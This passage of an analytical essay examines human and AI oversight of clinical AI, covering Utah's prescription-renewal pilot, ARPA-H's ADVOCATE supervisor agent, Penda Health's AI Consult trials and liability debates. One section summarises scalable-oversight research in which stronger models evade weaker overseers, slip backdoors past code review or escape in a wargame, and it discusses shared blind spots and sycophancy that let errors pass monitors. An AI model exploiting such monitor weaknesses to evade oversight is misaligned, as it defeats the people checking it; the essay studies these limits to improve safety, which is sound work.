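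| Requirement | Doctronic's renewals | Newer diagnosis and treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Review at the start | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | No published figure | At least 95% |
| Missed mandatory escalations | No published limit | None, over hundreds of cases |
| Final monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Return to full review | If the Office decides to require it | Immediately after a critical failure or severe adverse event |

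A 95% agreement rate is weak evidence about rare dangers. An AI could agree with physicians on 99% of renewals and be wrong about the one patient in 100 who is bleeding internally. The rule on missed escalations is more relevant, but by the rule of three, no misses in 300 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1%.

Most renewals are easy, so physician reviews include few difficult cases. If 2% of patients have a good reason not to get their renewal, 250 reviews would include only about five of them. The state could test the difficult cases with simulated patients. One might take a blood thinner and mention black stools, while another might request a drug that a hospital recently stopped. If the AI handled 300 such cases without a mistake, its error rate on dangerous requests would probably be below 1%. If 2% of all requests were dangerous, that would mean fewer than one serious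 error in 5,000 renewals. Physicians would need to review about 15,000 ordinary renewals to support the same claim. The simulated cases would have to resemble the real dangers, which is hard to guarantee, so they would supplement the reviews rather than replace them.

Planted errors could test how well physicians catch mistakes during Phase 1. If they catch only half of the serious ones, a clean record over 250 prescriptions provides about as much evidence as a clean record over 125 perfectly reviewed prescriptions.

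The Office has proposed a more selective approach for some higher-risk drugs. For three blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines before each refill, and refer the patient to a physician after any positive answer. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the first visit would come at day 60. At these visits, the physician can learn things missing from the AI's file.

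A rule for restoring full review needs a number as well. Suppose the state accepts one serious error per 1,000 renewals, physicians sample 1,000 a month, and full review returns if they find four or more errors in a month. If the AI stays at the accepted rate and the physicians catch every error in their sample, the rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the error rate rose fivefold, the rule would restore full review after the first month about three times in four, or about one time in four if the physicians caught only half of the errors. By then, with 10,000 renewals a month, about 50 patients would already have received a seriously wrong renewal. For the most dangerous errors, a single confirmed case is therefore a better trigger, as in the newer pilots.

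Changes to the AI are another reason to bring review back. Doctronic proposes to improve the AI continuously by feeding results from patients into its training and updating its guidelines, so the version that enters Phase 3 may differ from the one physicians checked in Phase 1. Restarting Phase 1 after every small update would keep the pilot there indefinitely. The state could instead require Doctronic to rerun the simulated cases after each update, and return a drug group to full review if the new version gets a dangerous case wrong.

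## AI systems that check the diagnostic AI

Utah's plan picks renewals for later review at random, so physicians would spend most of their time on renewals with nothing wrong. A second AI could instead read everything the diagnostic AI produces and send physicians only the risky cases. If it sent them a tenth of the drafts, the clinic with 2,000 drafts a day would need five physicians for review instead of 50.

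g-AMIE's guardrail agent already checks another agent's replies, but only for forbidden advice. A supervising AI would have to judge whether the advice is right. It would also save those 45 physicians only if the other 1,800 drafts could take effect without anybody reading them, so any error it missed would reach a patient.

### The ADVOCATE program

The US government is funding a supervisor of this kind through ADVOCATE, a program of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). The program's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes two AI agents, the supervisor and a heart agent. A doctor would prescribe the heart agent to a patient, much like a drug. Between appointments, it would talk with the patient, read health records and data from wearable devices, suggest diagnoses, and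 order or change some heart medicines on its own. The program now focuses on heart failure.

The supervisory agent would monitor the heart agent in real time. It would estimate the urgency of the patient's condition, the accuracy and uncertainty of the heart agent's reasoning, and the potential harm from acting or doing nothing. It would then let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisor could stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants a supervisor that works for any disease, and its stated goal is to remove the need for clinicians to approve an AI's output before it takes effect. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that "more automation is preferred" for both agents.

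John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. ARPA-H mainly argues that the technology would improve access to care, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. It also expects participating health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Requiring approval answers part of Whyte's objection, but the supervisory AI would have to recognize many of those situations itself.

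ARPA-H has since chosen the teams. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each building a heart agent, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems. Stanford University is building the supervisor, which has three stages that use increasing amounts of computing power. A filter looks for unusual outputs, a set of rules screens them, and an auditing agent researches the difficult ones and explains its verdict on each claim. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million program.

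Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor is the harder of the two agents to build. Only one team, at Stanford, is building it. ARPA-H plans to drop weak teams after each round of tests, but it has no competing supervisor to use if Stanford's fails.

| Months | Work | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Build prototypes | From month 9, simulated patients |
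| 13–24 | Connect the agents to health systems and prepare for the FDA | From month 21, comparison of the heart agents with cardiologists |
| 25–39 | Use the agents in patient care | Randomized comparison with usual care |

The heart agent needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device, and its developers must submit the application within 24 months of receiving a contract. The supervisor would go through a different process, in which the FDA qualifies a tool for evaluating other devices. ARPA-H planned to select teams in June 2026. On that schedule, the applications would be due in mid-2028 and the last trials would end in the fall of 2029.

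### The supervisor's targets

By the second round of tests, the supervisor must score above 95% at judging the heart agent's accuracy and above 97% at judging urgency and risk. It must also respond within a second. The heart agent's rate of serious errors must be below 3%.

These targets are less demanding than they look, because they don't separate missed errors from false alarms. Suppose the heart agent takes 1,000 actions and 30 are seriously wrong. A supervisor that approved all 1,000 would be right 97% of the time without catching a single error. A supervisor that correctly judged 95% of the wrong actions and 95% of the sound ones would score lower, but it would catch 28 or 29 of the errors and raise about 48 false alarms. Physicians would then review 77 cases instead of 1,000, and more than a third of those would contain a serious error.

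The evaluators also plan to test unusual and extreme cases, which should expose a supervisor that approves nearly everything. A clearer target would combine the share of serious errors the supervisor catches and the share of sound actions it sends to a clinician.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence on AI checkers in real clinics comes from a system that checks clinicians rather than another AI. At Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviewed the officers' notes during the visit each time they finished a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green mark meant no concerns, and a yellow one offered optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then continue without following it.

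AI Consult can prompt a clinician to collect information that the AI doesn't have. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect without AI Consult.

Penda and OpenAI tested AI Consult in early 2025 by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred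 in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

At first, the clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert about as often as visits in the other group, where AI Consult ran silently. After Penda coached the clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues, the share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to about 20%, against 40% in the other group.

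The final color was a useful but imperfect guide to quality. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, including in visits where the clinician never saw the color.

| Final color | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

If physicians had reviewed only the visits that GPT-4o marked red, they would have missed the diagnostic errors in a fifth of the green ones. Some of these errors were probably differences of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more than chance would predict. A green mark from this tool would not have been a good reason to skip a review, though a newer model would presumably sort the visits better.

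The study has other limits. The physicians rated notes without seeing the patients, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Patients with the tool were slightly less likely to say they still felt unwell, but the difference could be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

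Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better with AI Consult in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The tool again improved the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial rules out a large short-term benefit but not a small one, and a small one may be all that is possible when 98% of patients do well without the tool.

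In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In ADVOCATE, the share of errors corrected would be the share the supervisor flags multiplied by the share of those flags that clinicians act on. If the supervisor flagged 95% of serious errors and clinicians ignored 23% of its flags, they would correct at most 73% of the errors.

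A missed error is also more serious in ADVOCATE, because the heart agent's decision takes effect when the supervisor overlooks something. With AI Consult, the clinician still made the decision, as before.

### Debate, critique and the capability gap

AI safety researchers have worked on similar checkers for years, mostly to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge decides who is right. For example, one might argue that a breathless patient's heart failure is getting worse and the other that she has pneumonia. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which weak language models judged stronger ones. Oversight worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too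 large.

In *AI critique*, a model looks for flaws in an answer, and a person or another model decides what to do about them. AI Consult is a practical example. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combines several weaker critics. Each critic scores a proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty on the action grows with the difference between the two scores. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful outcome and less cautious after a safe one. With a target harm rate of 1%, one harmful outcome raises its caution 99 times as much as one safe outcome lowers it. In a test on software tasks, weaker critics constrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm, and the rate of harmful actions stayed close to the target.

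This method would be hard to use in medicine, because it needs a reliably safe default and a way to learn of any harm quickly. Leaving a prescription unchanged can be dangerous for a patient whose heart failure is getting worse, and the clinic may not learn of the harm for weeks.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in general ability between an overseer and its opponent. Language models played four games in which the overseer tried to stop the opponent from evading oversight. The researchers rated the models' ability with Elo scores, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger than the overseer.

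| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Success rates also fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

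The percentages don't apply to ADVOCATE, because the opponents in these games were trying to win and the heart agent is not trying to get errors past its supervisor. The differences between the games are more relevant. On one set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should choose forms of oversight that favor the overseer. In medicine, checking a dose against a protocol probably favors the overseer, but noticing that the heart agent never asked an important question probably doesn't.

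There is little practical experience with using AI to check AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, an AI that sorts cases for physicians would be useful even if it is no better at medicine than they are.

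### Errors that two models share

A second check is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose the heart agent makes 30 serious errors and the supervisor misses 10% of errors in general. If its misses are unrelated to the heart agent's weaknesses, three errors get through. But suppose ten of the 30 come from a mistake that both models share, such as an outdated rule about a drug. The supervisor then misses all ten, plus two of the other 20, so 12 get through. A test with planted errors unrelated to that shared mistake would still show that the supervisor catches 90%.

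The Penda study contains a hint of this problem. Korom and colleagues also used two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, to grade the notes. Treatment errors fell by 13% according to the physicians' ratings, 22% according to GPT-4.1's and 19% according to o3's. One explanation is that clinicians learned to write notes that met GPT-4o's criteria, and related models scored them well for the same reasons. Korom and colleagues raise a similar possibility. But the evidence is weak, because the models' estimates for diagnosis were close to the physicians', and each model's ratings agreed with the physicians' more than the physicians' ratings agreed with one another.

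ARPA-H requires its two agents to be developed and trained separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree too readily. Organizations that wanted to build both agents had to submit technically independent proposals.

The two agents may make the same mistakes even if they are trained separately. ARPA-H excluded proposals to build a large general model from scratch, so every team starts from an existing one. Two teams could start from the same model, and a model developer listed in ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Teaming Profiles* offered its models for both agents. Both agents will also learn from the same health systems' records and clinician feedback. If those clinicians habitually prescribe too low a dose, both agents may learn to treat that dose as normal.

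Using models from different companies would reduce the overlap, though companies train on much of the same medical literature. Fixed rules differ more from a language model than another language model does. Updoc's heart agent has to check every proposed action against clinician-written rules before carrying it out, and Stanford's supervisor includes a rule-based stage. Rules can reliably stop a forbidden dose but will miss any mistake that nobody wrote a rule for.

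The evaluators could measure the overlap directly by giving the supervisor two sets of errors of similar difficulty, one from the heart agent and one from physicians. If the supervisor caught 90% of the physicians' errors but only 60% of the heart agent's, the two models would probably share blind spots.

### Critiques that reinforce a mistake

When the supervisor sends a case to a physician, it may also influence her judgment. If it includes a note that the case is urgent but the heart agent's diagnosis looks sound, she may treat the agreement between the two AIs as independent confirmation when both are repeating the same error.

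Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of AI-assisted checking. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so the guidance can't be the only cause. People tend to look for support for an answer they have already seen, and an AI's critique can supply more of it.

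Another of their experiments suggests a partial remedy. Participants answered difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Some of them read its arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. The method should therefore work best on cases where the AI is unusually likely to be wrong, which are the cases a good supervisor would select. The supervisor could then show the physician the strongest arguments for and against the heart agent's plan instead of a single verdict. The participants were not experts in the subjects, so the method still needs to be tested with physicians.

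### Checking the supervisor

Someone also has to check whether the supervisor works, and a third AI would itself need checking. The Johns Hopkins evaluators are better suited to this because they are people outside the teams, but their early tests use simulated patients. Once the system is in use, physicians will also have to read a random sample of the cases the supervisor let through.

Outcome data can reveal errors that every reviewer overlooked. ADVOCATE's final trials will count hospitalizations, emergency visits and deaths among patients with the heart agent and patients with usual care. Measuring differences in rare outcomes requires very large trials. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospitalizations and deaths at Penda would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Hospitalization is much more common in heart failure, so ADVOCATE should need far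 fewer patients. But the heart agent and its supervisor will work together in these trials, so a good result could mean that the supervisor caught many errors or that the heart agent rarely made any.

Running the supervisor in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but doesn't act on them, would help separate the two. Kaiser Permanente plans to do this in its tests. Physicians would still approve every action, and researchers could later check what the supervisor would have let through. Penda's silent alerts already provided similar information. In the group without AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the tool recorded several red alerts that the clinician could not see.

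## Who answers for a decision the AI drafted

If ADVOCATE's supervisor lets a wrong prescription through, no physician will have approved it, and the patient may reasonably ask who is responsible. Many physicians and regulators see this as a reason to keep a person in charge, however accurate the AI becomes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Patients are owed somebody who can answer for decisions about their care.
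2. Only a licensed person can answer for such a decision.
3. A licensed person must therefore make it.

This argument depends on what answering for a decision involves, and on whether signing the decision is enough. It doesn't require the physician to be right more often than the AI, so it could hold even if physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse.

### What patients are owed

Suppose an AI overlooks an inflamed gallbladder and a physician approves its draft. The patient may want an explanation, money for the longer hospital stay, a penalty for anyone who was careless, and some assurance that the next patient will be safer. The physician and the AI's developer can each meet some of these demands better than others.

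| What the patient may want | From the physician who signed | From the AI's developer |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Her reasons, if she had any of her own | A record of the AI's output, though its stated reasons may not be how it reached the answer |
| Compensation | Payment through her malpractice insurance | Payment from the company or its insurer, if it is liable |
| Discipline | Restriction or loss of her license | Nothing from medical boards, though other regulators may act against the product |
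| A safer system | A change in her own practice | A correction that reaches every later patient |

The second premise is therefore too strong. A company can compensate a patient, and it is better placed than any physician to fix the AI. Hospitals already answer for mistakes by the people they employ. But only the physician can explain why she thought the plan suited this patient, and only if she considered whether it did.

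### The medical boards' position

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents 71 boards that regulate American physicians, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. The guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that results. It is nonbinding, as JD Supra points out, but likely to influence how boards treat complaints.

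Under the guidance, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to explain why. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reasons and be ready to defend the choice if the patient is harmed. When an AI is too complex to explain step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

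Requiring a rationale is useful because it prevents overseers from signing without thinking, but the requirement is easier to meet by agreeing. g-AMIE's note already contains the reasons for its diagnosis, while an overseer who rejects the diagnosis has to write her own reasons and may have to defend them later. A physician who mainly wants to avoid trouble with her board will therefore be tempted to approve.

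Ashoo thinks the rule made sense in 2024 but questions whether physicians can still verify AI output. The experiments with planted errors give good reason for that doubt.

The FSMB's position also reflects the limits of the boards' authority. Boards regulate physicians, not tools, so a board acting on a patient's complaint can only examine what the physician did. This explains why boards hold physicians responsible, but it doesn't show that the physician is always most at fault. The FSMB also wants scrutiny of the physician to increase as an AI's functions come closer to practicing medicine. That is a reasonable response to risk, but it increases physicians' responsibility even as the AI takes over more of their work.

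### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants physicians to remain central to care but to carry less of the liability. In August 2026, it and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that lists "five enduring responsibilities" of physicians, according to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026). The responsibilities include human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology, Axios reports. In November, the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

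The AMA also published a brief on liability in October. It assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Physicians have no control over much of an AI's design and deployment, so in the AMA's view they shouldn't have to protect patients from the harm it may do. The brief also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These contract terms make one party cover another's legal losses, and they can move the cost of an AI's mistake from the company that built it to the clinic that bought it.

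The AMA went further at its November meeting. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes three demands:

- legal protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- mandatory liability insurance for AI companies, which would also have to disclose performance data and limitations
- liability for hospitals, insurers and others who require physicians to use a particular product, if it causes harmful errors

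Physicians can consistently want both authority over a decision and some protection from liability for it. A surgeon answers for an operation but not for a hidden flaw in the steel of an implant. When an AI drafts a wrong diagnosis, however, it is hard to say whether the error is a flaw in the product or something the physician should have noticed.

The phrase "as intended" does not settle how much checking a physician must do to be shielded from liability. If the developer's instructions tell physicians to verify every output, a physician who missed an error arguably did not use the product as intended, so the shield would fail when she needed it. If the instructions don't require verification, the shield might protect a physician who approved a draft without reading it. A workable law would have to specify how much checking is enough.

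The AMA's members would benefit from keeping the work while shedding some of the risk, so the proposal deserves careful scrutiny. Its point about mandates is still strong, because a physician who can't refuse a tool has little control over the danger it creates. The AMA has held this view for years. An earlier policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, assigns all liability to whoever mandates an AI. It also requires developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis, because they are in the best position to manage it. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the second premise, since it treats a company as able to answer for a diagnosis.

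### Parsons and Rodman on treatment decisions

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the physician's role more carefully in an October 2026 essay in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes the essay at length. They accept that AI can already match or beat physicians at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it involves deciding which risks a particular patient should take.

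Guidelines recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke in a man with an irregular heartbeat, but he lives alone and falls often, so he could bleed badly before anyone finds him. Another patient with the same test results might fear a stroke far more than a bleed. Parsons and Rodman argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

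One objection is that the patient bears the risk, so the choice is arguably his. An AI could ask him what he fears most, and patient actors rated g-AMIE well for listening. But he may want advice from somebody who has seen other patients live with each choice and will still be there if this one goes badly. The argument is weaker for routine decisions. Renewing a blood pressure drug that has worked for years usually involves no departure from the guideline, so there is little for a person to take responsibility for.

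A personal stake can also distort judgment. A physician who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient. It is uncertain whether a stake makes physicians better at finding an AI's mistakes. In a simulation, junior clinicians caught no more errors when the clinical stakes were higher, but their own careers were not at risk.

Parsons and Rodman argue that human responsibility is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". They also value the clinician's expectation of seeing the patient again. g-AMIE's overseer never meets the patient, and an Akido doctor may approve a plan from the file alone. Both could lose their licenses, but neither necessarily has a relationship with the patient to protect. The essay's argument therefore counts against quick remote sign-off nearly as much as against autonomous AI.

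### Insuring or licensing the AI

Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription pilot, has tried the opposite approach by buying a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI (Salivio, 2026, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*). The company says this gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said of possible harm to patients that "we will take the risk".

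The AI itself can't be held responsible, since it has no money and cannot appear in court. The insurance policy commits an insurer to pay some claims against the company. For a patient who needs compensation, that may be as good as a claim against a physician, or better if the company doesn't dispute that it is responsible. The patient would still lack a person who could explain the decision.

Insurance also gives an insurer outside the company a financial reason to care about the error rate. Suppose the AI renews 100,000 prescriptions a year at $4 each and gets 100 of them seriously wrong. A single payout of $400,000 would use up the year's revenue, so an insurer could not sensibly set a premium without estimating how many of those errors will lead to claims. Doctronic expects its pricing to change, but an insurer would still need that estimate.

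Insurers are a limited check because they count claims, and many injured patients never make one. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from NSO, which provides malpractice insurance for nurses, includes the chance of redress in its assessment of risk. That chance depends on how easy negligence is to prove and on whether the patient's characteristics make the case attractive to a lawyer. An AI that mostly harmed people with no lawyer and no regular doctor could therefore have low premiums despite a high error rate. Utah would need its own reviews even if a private insurer were satisfied.

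Some proposals would treat the AI more like a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. According to Axios, the FDA raised the possibility in an August 2026 discussion paper of assessing devices built on generative AI much as physicians are assessed.

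Licensing an AI could involve an examination, a list of permitted tasks and a supervised trial period. The authorities could also revoke the license, which would remove the AI from every patient's care at once. Parsons and Rodman correctly object that an AI has nothing to lose, but the company would lose its product. The AMA's policy against licensing AI as a physician would not necessarily rule out a narrower permit, such as one for renewing cholesterol drugs.

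### Answering for a decision without making it

Even if a licensed person must answer for every medical decision, that person doesn't have to make each one. An attending physician answers for some of what a resident decides overnight. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart automatically, but the cardiologist answers for choosing and programming the device, and the manufacturer answers for a malfunction. ADVOCATE's plan to have doctors prescribe the heart agent resembles this arrangement.

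A defibrillator does one narrow job under rules that engineers can test thoroughly, whereas a language model may receive almost any question. Still, the comparison is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A named physician could choose the AI, limit what it may do, read a sample of its cases and have the authority to switch it off. She would answer for those choices, and she could explain them far better than a draft she approved among a hundred others that day.

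Requiring a physician to make every decision can also harm patients. When the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer can easily add more errors than she removes. If the errors she added were as serious as those she removed, patients would have somebody to answer for the decision, but there would be more mistakes. Some patients might accept that trade, but the accountability argument doesn't justify making it for them without telling them.

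### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to relying on sign-off is that it can make a physician responsible for errors she had no real chance to detect. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Directing blame at the nearest human operator protects the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

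A physician overseeing the AI is in a similar position if her screen leaves out the patient's pulse. If the patient was in fact bleeding, the record will show her name and when she approved the draft, but it may not show that the AI failed to ask a relevant question.

In an Alabama wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. A developer can thus use the physician's final say as a defense. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

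The patient could end up even worse off than the physician. To win a malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague. In the patient-message experiment, at most seven of 20 physicians corrected any given error, so a physician who missed one could point out that most of her peers did too. Courts can find a common practice careless, but the argument would help her. If the contract also protected the developer, the patient might have no successful claim against either the physician or the developer. Sign-off would then not provide what is claimed for it in the first premise.

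In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies require. He also argued that having a human overseer can make a flawed system seem acceptable. He proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. A clinic that followed this rule would have to test how often its physicians catch errors before advertising physician review as a safeguard.

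Defenders of sign-off reply that physicians have more training and authority than many of the officials Green had in mind, and that they can refuse to sign. Defenders also argue that a physician who may have to pay for an AI's mistakes has a reason to demand a better AI, and that physicians as a group have enough influence for developers to listen. Their most persuasive reply is that a crumple zone results from how the law divides blame, so the remedy may be to keep the reviewer and divide the blame differently. The AMA takes roughly this view in its brief.

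That reply works if the reviewer catches a useful share of errors. If she doesn't, sharing the blame is fairer to her but doesn't protect the next patient. The reply that she can refuse a draft also holds only if her workload is realistic. A physician with 240 drafts a day at two minutes each may have the right to refuse any of them, but she can't investigate many before the others pile up.

### What the law requires

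In the United States, federal law allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and states decide who qualifies. An AI therefore normally needs a human prescriber, which is why Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah. The boundary between state authority and federal device law is unclear. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Salivio that Doctronic's system could fall under state authority because it acts as a practitioner, but that the FDA can also regulate AI as a medical device when it is used to diagnose or treat disease. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, described such systems as devices "purporting to practice medicine".

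Congress exempted some clinical decision software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

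The law thus regulates the software less on the assumption that a professional can check it. But the test depends on what the software is intended to let physicians do, so a product that displays its reasons could pass even if busy physicians approve nearly everything. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) warns that some decision support with clinical uses falls entirely outside FDA oversight. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, while the device makers' trade group wants it to keep its current approach.

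Physicians can also have duties towards patients as a group. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) describes a federal rule that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but opposed the new liability for physicians. An individual doctor would have trouble detecting such discrimination because she sees too few of the AI's cases to compare how it treats different groups.

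The European Union regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

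These duties come closer to meeting Elish's objection, because the developer and the clinic have to make oversight possible before anyone can blame the overseer. But awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A developer could put a warning about the bias on every screen without showing that overseers catch more errors.

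The duties also do not yet apply to most diagnostic AI. The Act became law in August 2024, but under its original timetable the high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, only from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay that could push this to August 2, 2028. A separate EU directive on product liability applies sooner, to products sold after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI, and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

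### What would make the physician's responsibility fair

A physician can fairly answer for an error in an AI's draft only if she could have found it. She needs enough time to find it, and her employer usually decides how much she gets. If an error takes 12 minutes to find and the clinic schedules two-minute reviews, the clinic should answer for missing it. She also needs the relevant information. A reviewer in Utah who cannot see last week's kidney test should not be blamed for renewing a drug that the test would have ruled out, unless there was some sign that she should ask.

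The physician also needs to be able to reject a particular draft and to refuse to use the tool at all. Refusal has to be practical as well as permitted. If she loses pay or gets a worse performance score whenever she sends a case back, she has less authority in practice than she does under her contract.

Finally, she needs to know how often the AI is wrong, and in which kinds of cases. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' decisions in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but four, according to Salivio. That figure doesn't measure how often the AI and the physicians were both wrong, or how the AI performs on renewals for patients with incomplete records. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the AMA wants decision tools to give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate and trust". Error rates for different kinds of cases would help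 more than a longer explanation of each answer, because she could use them to decide where to spend her time.

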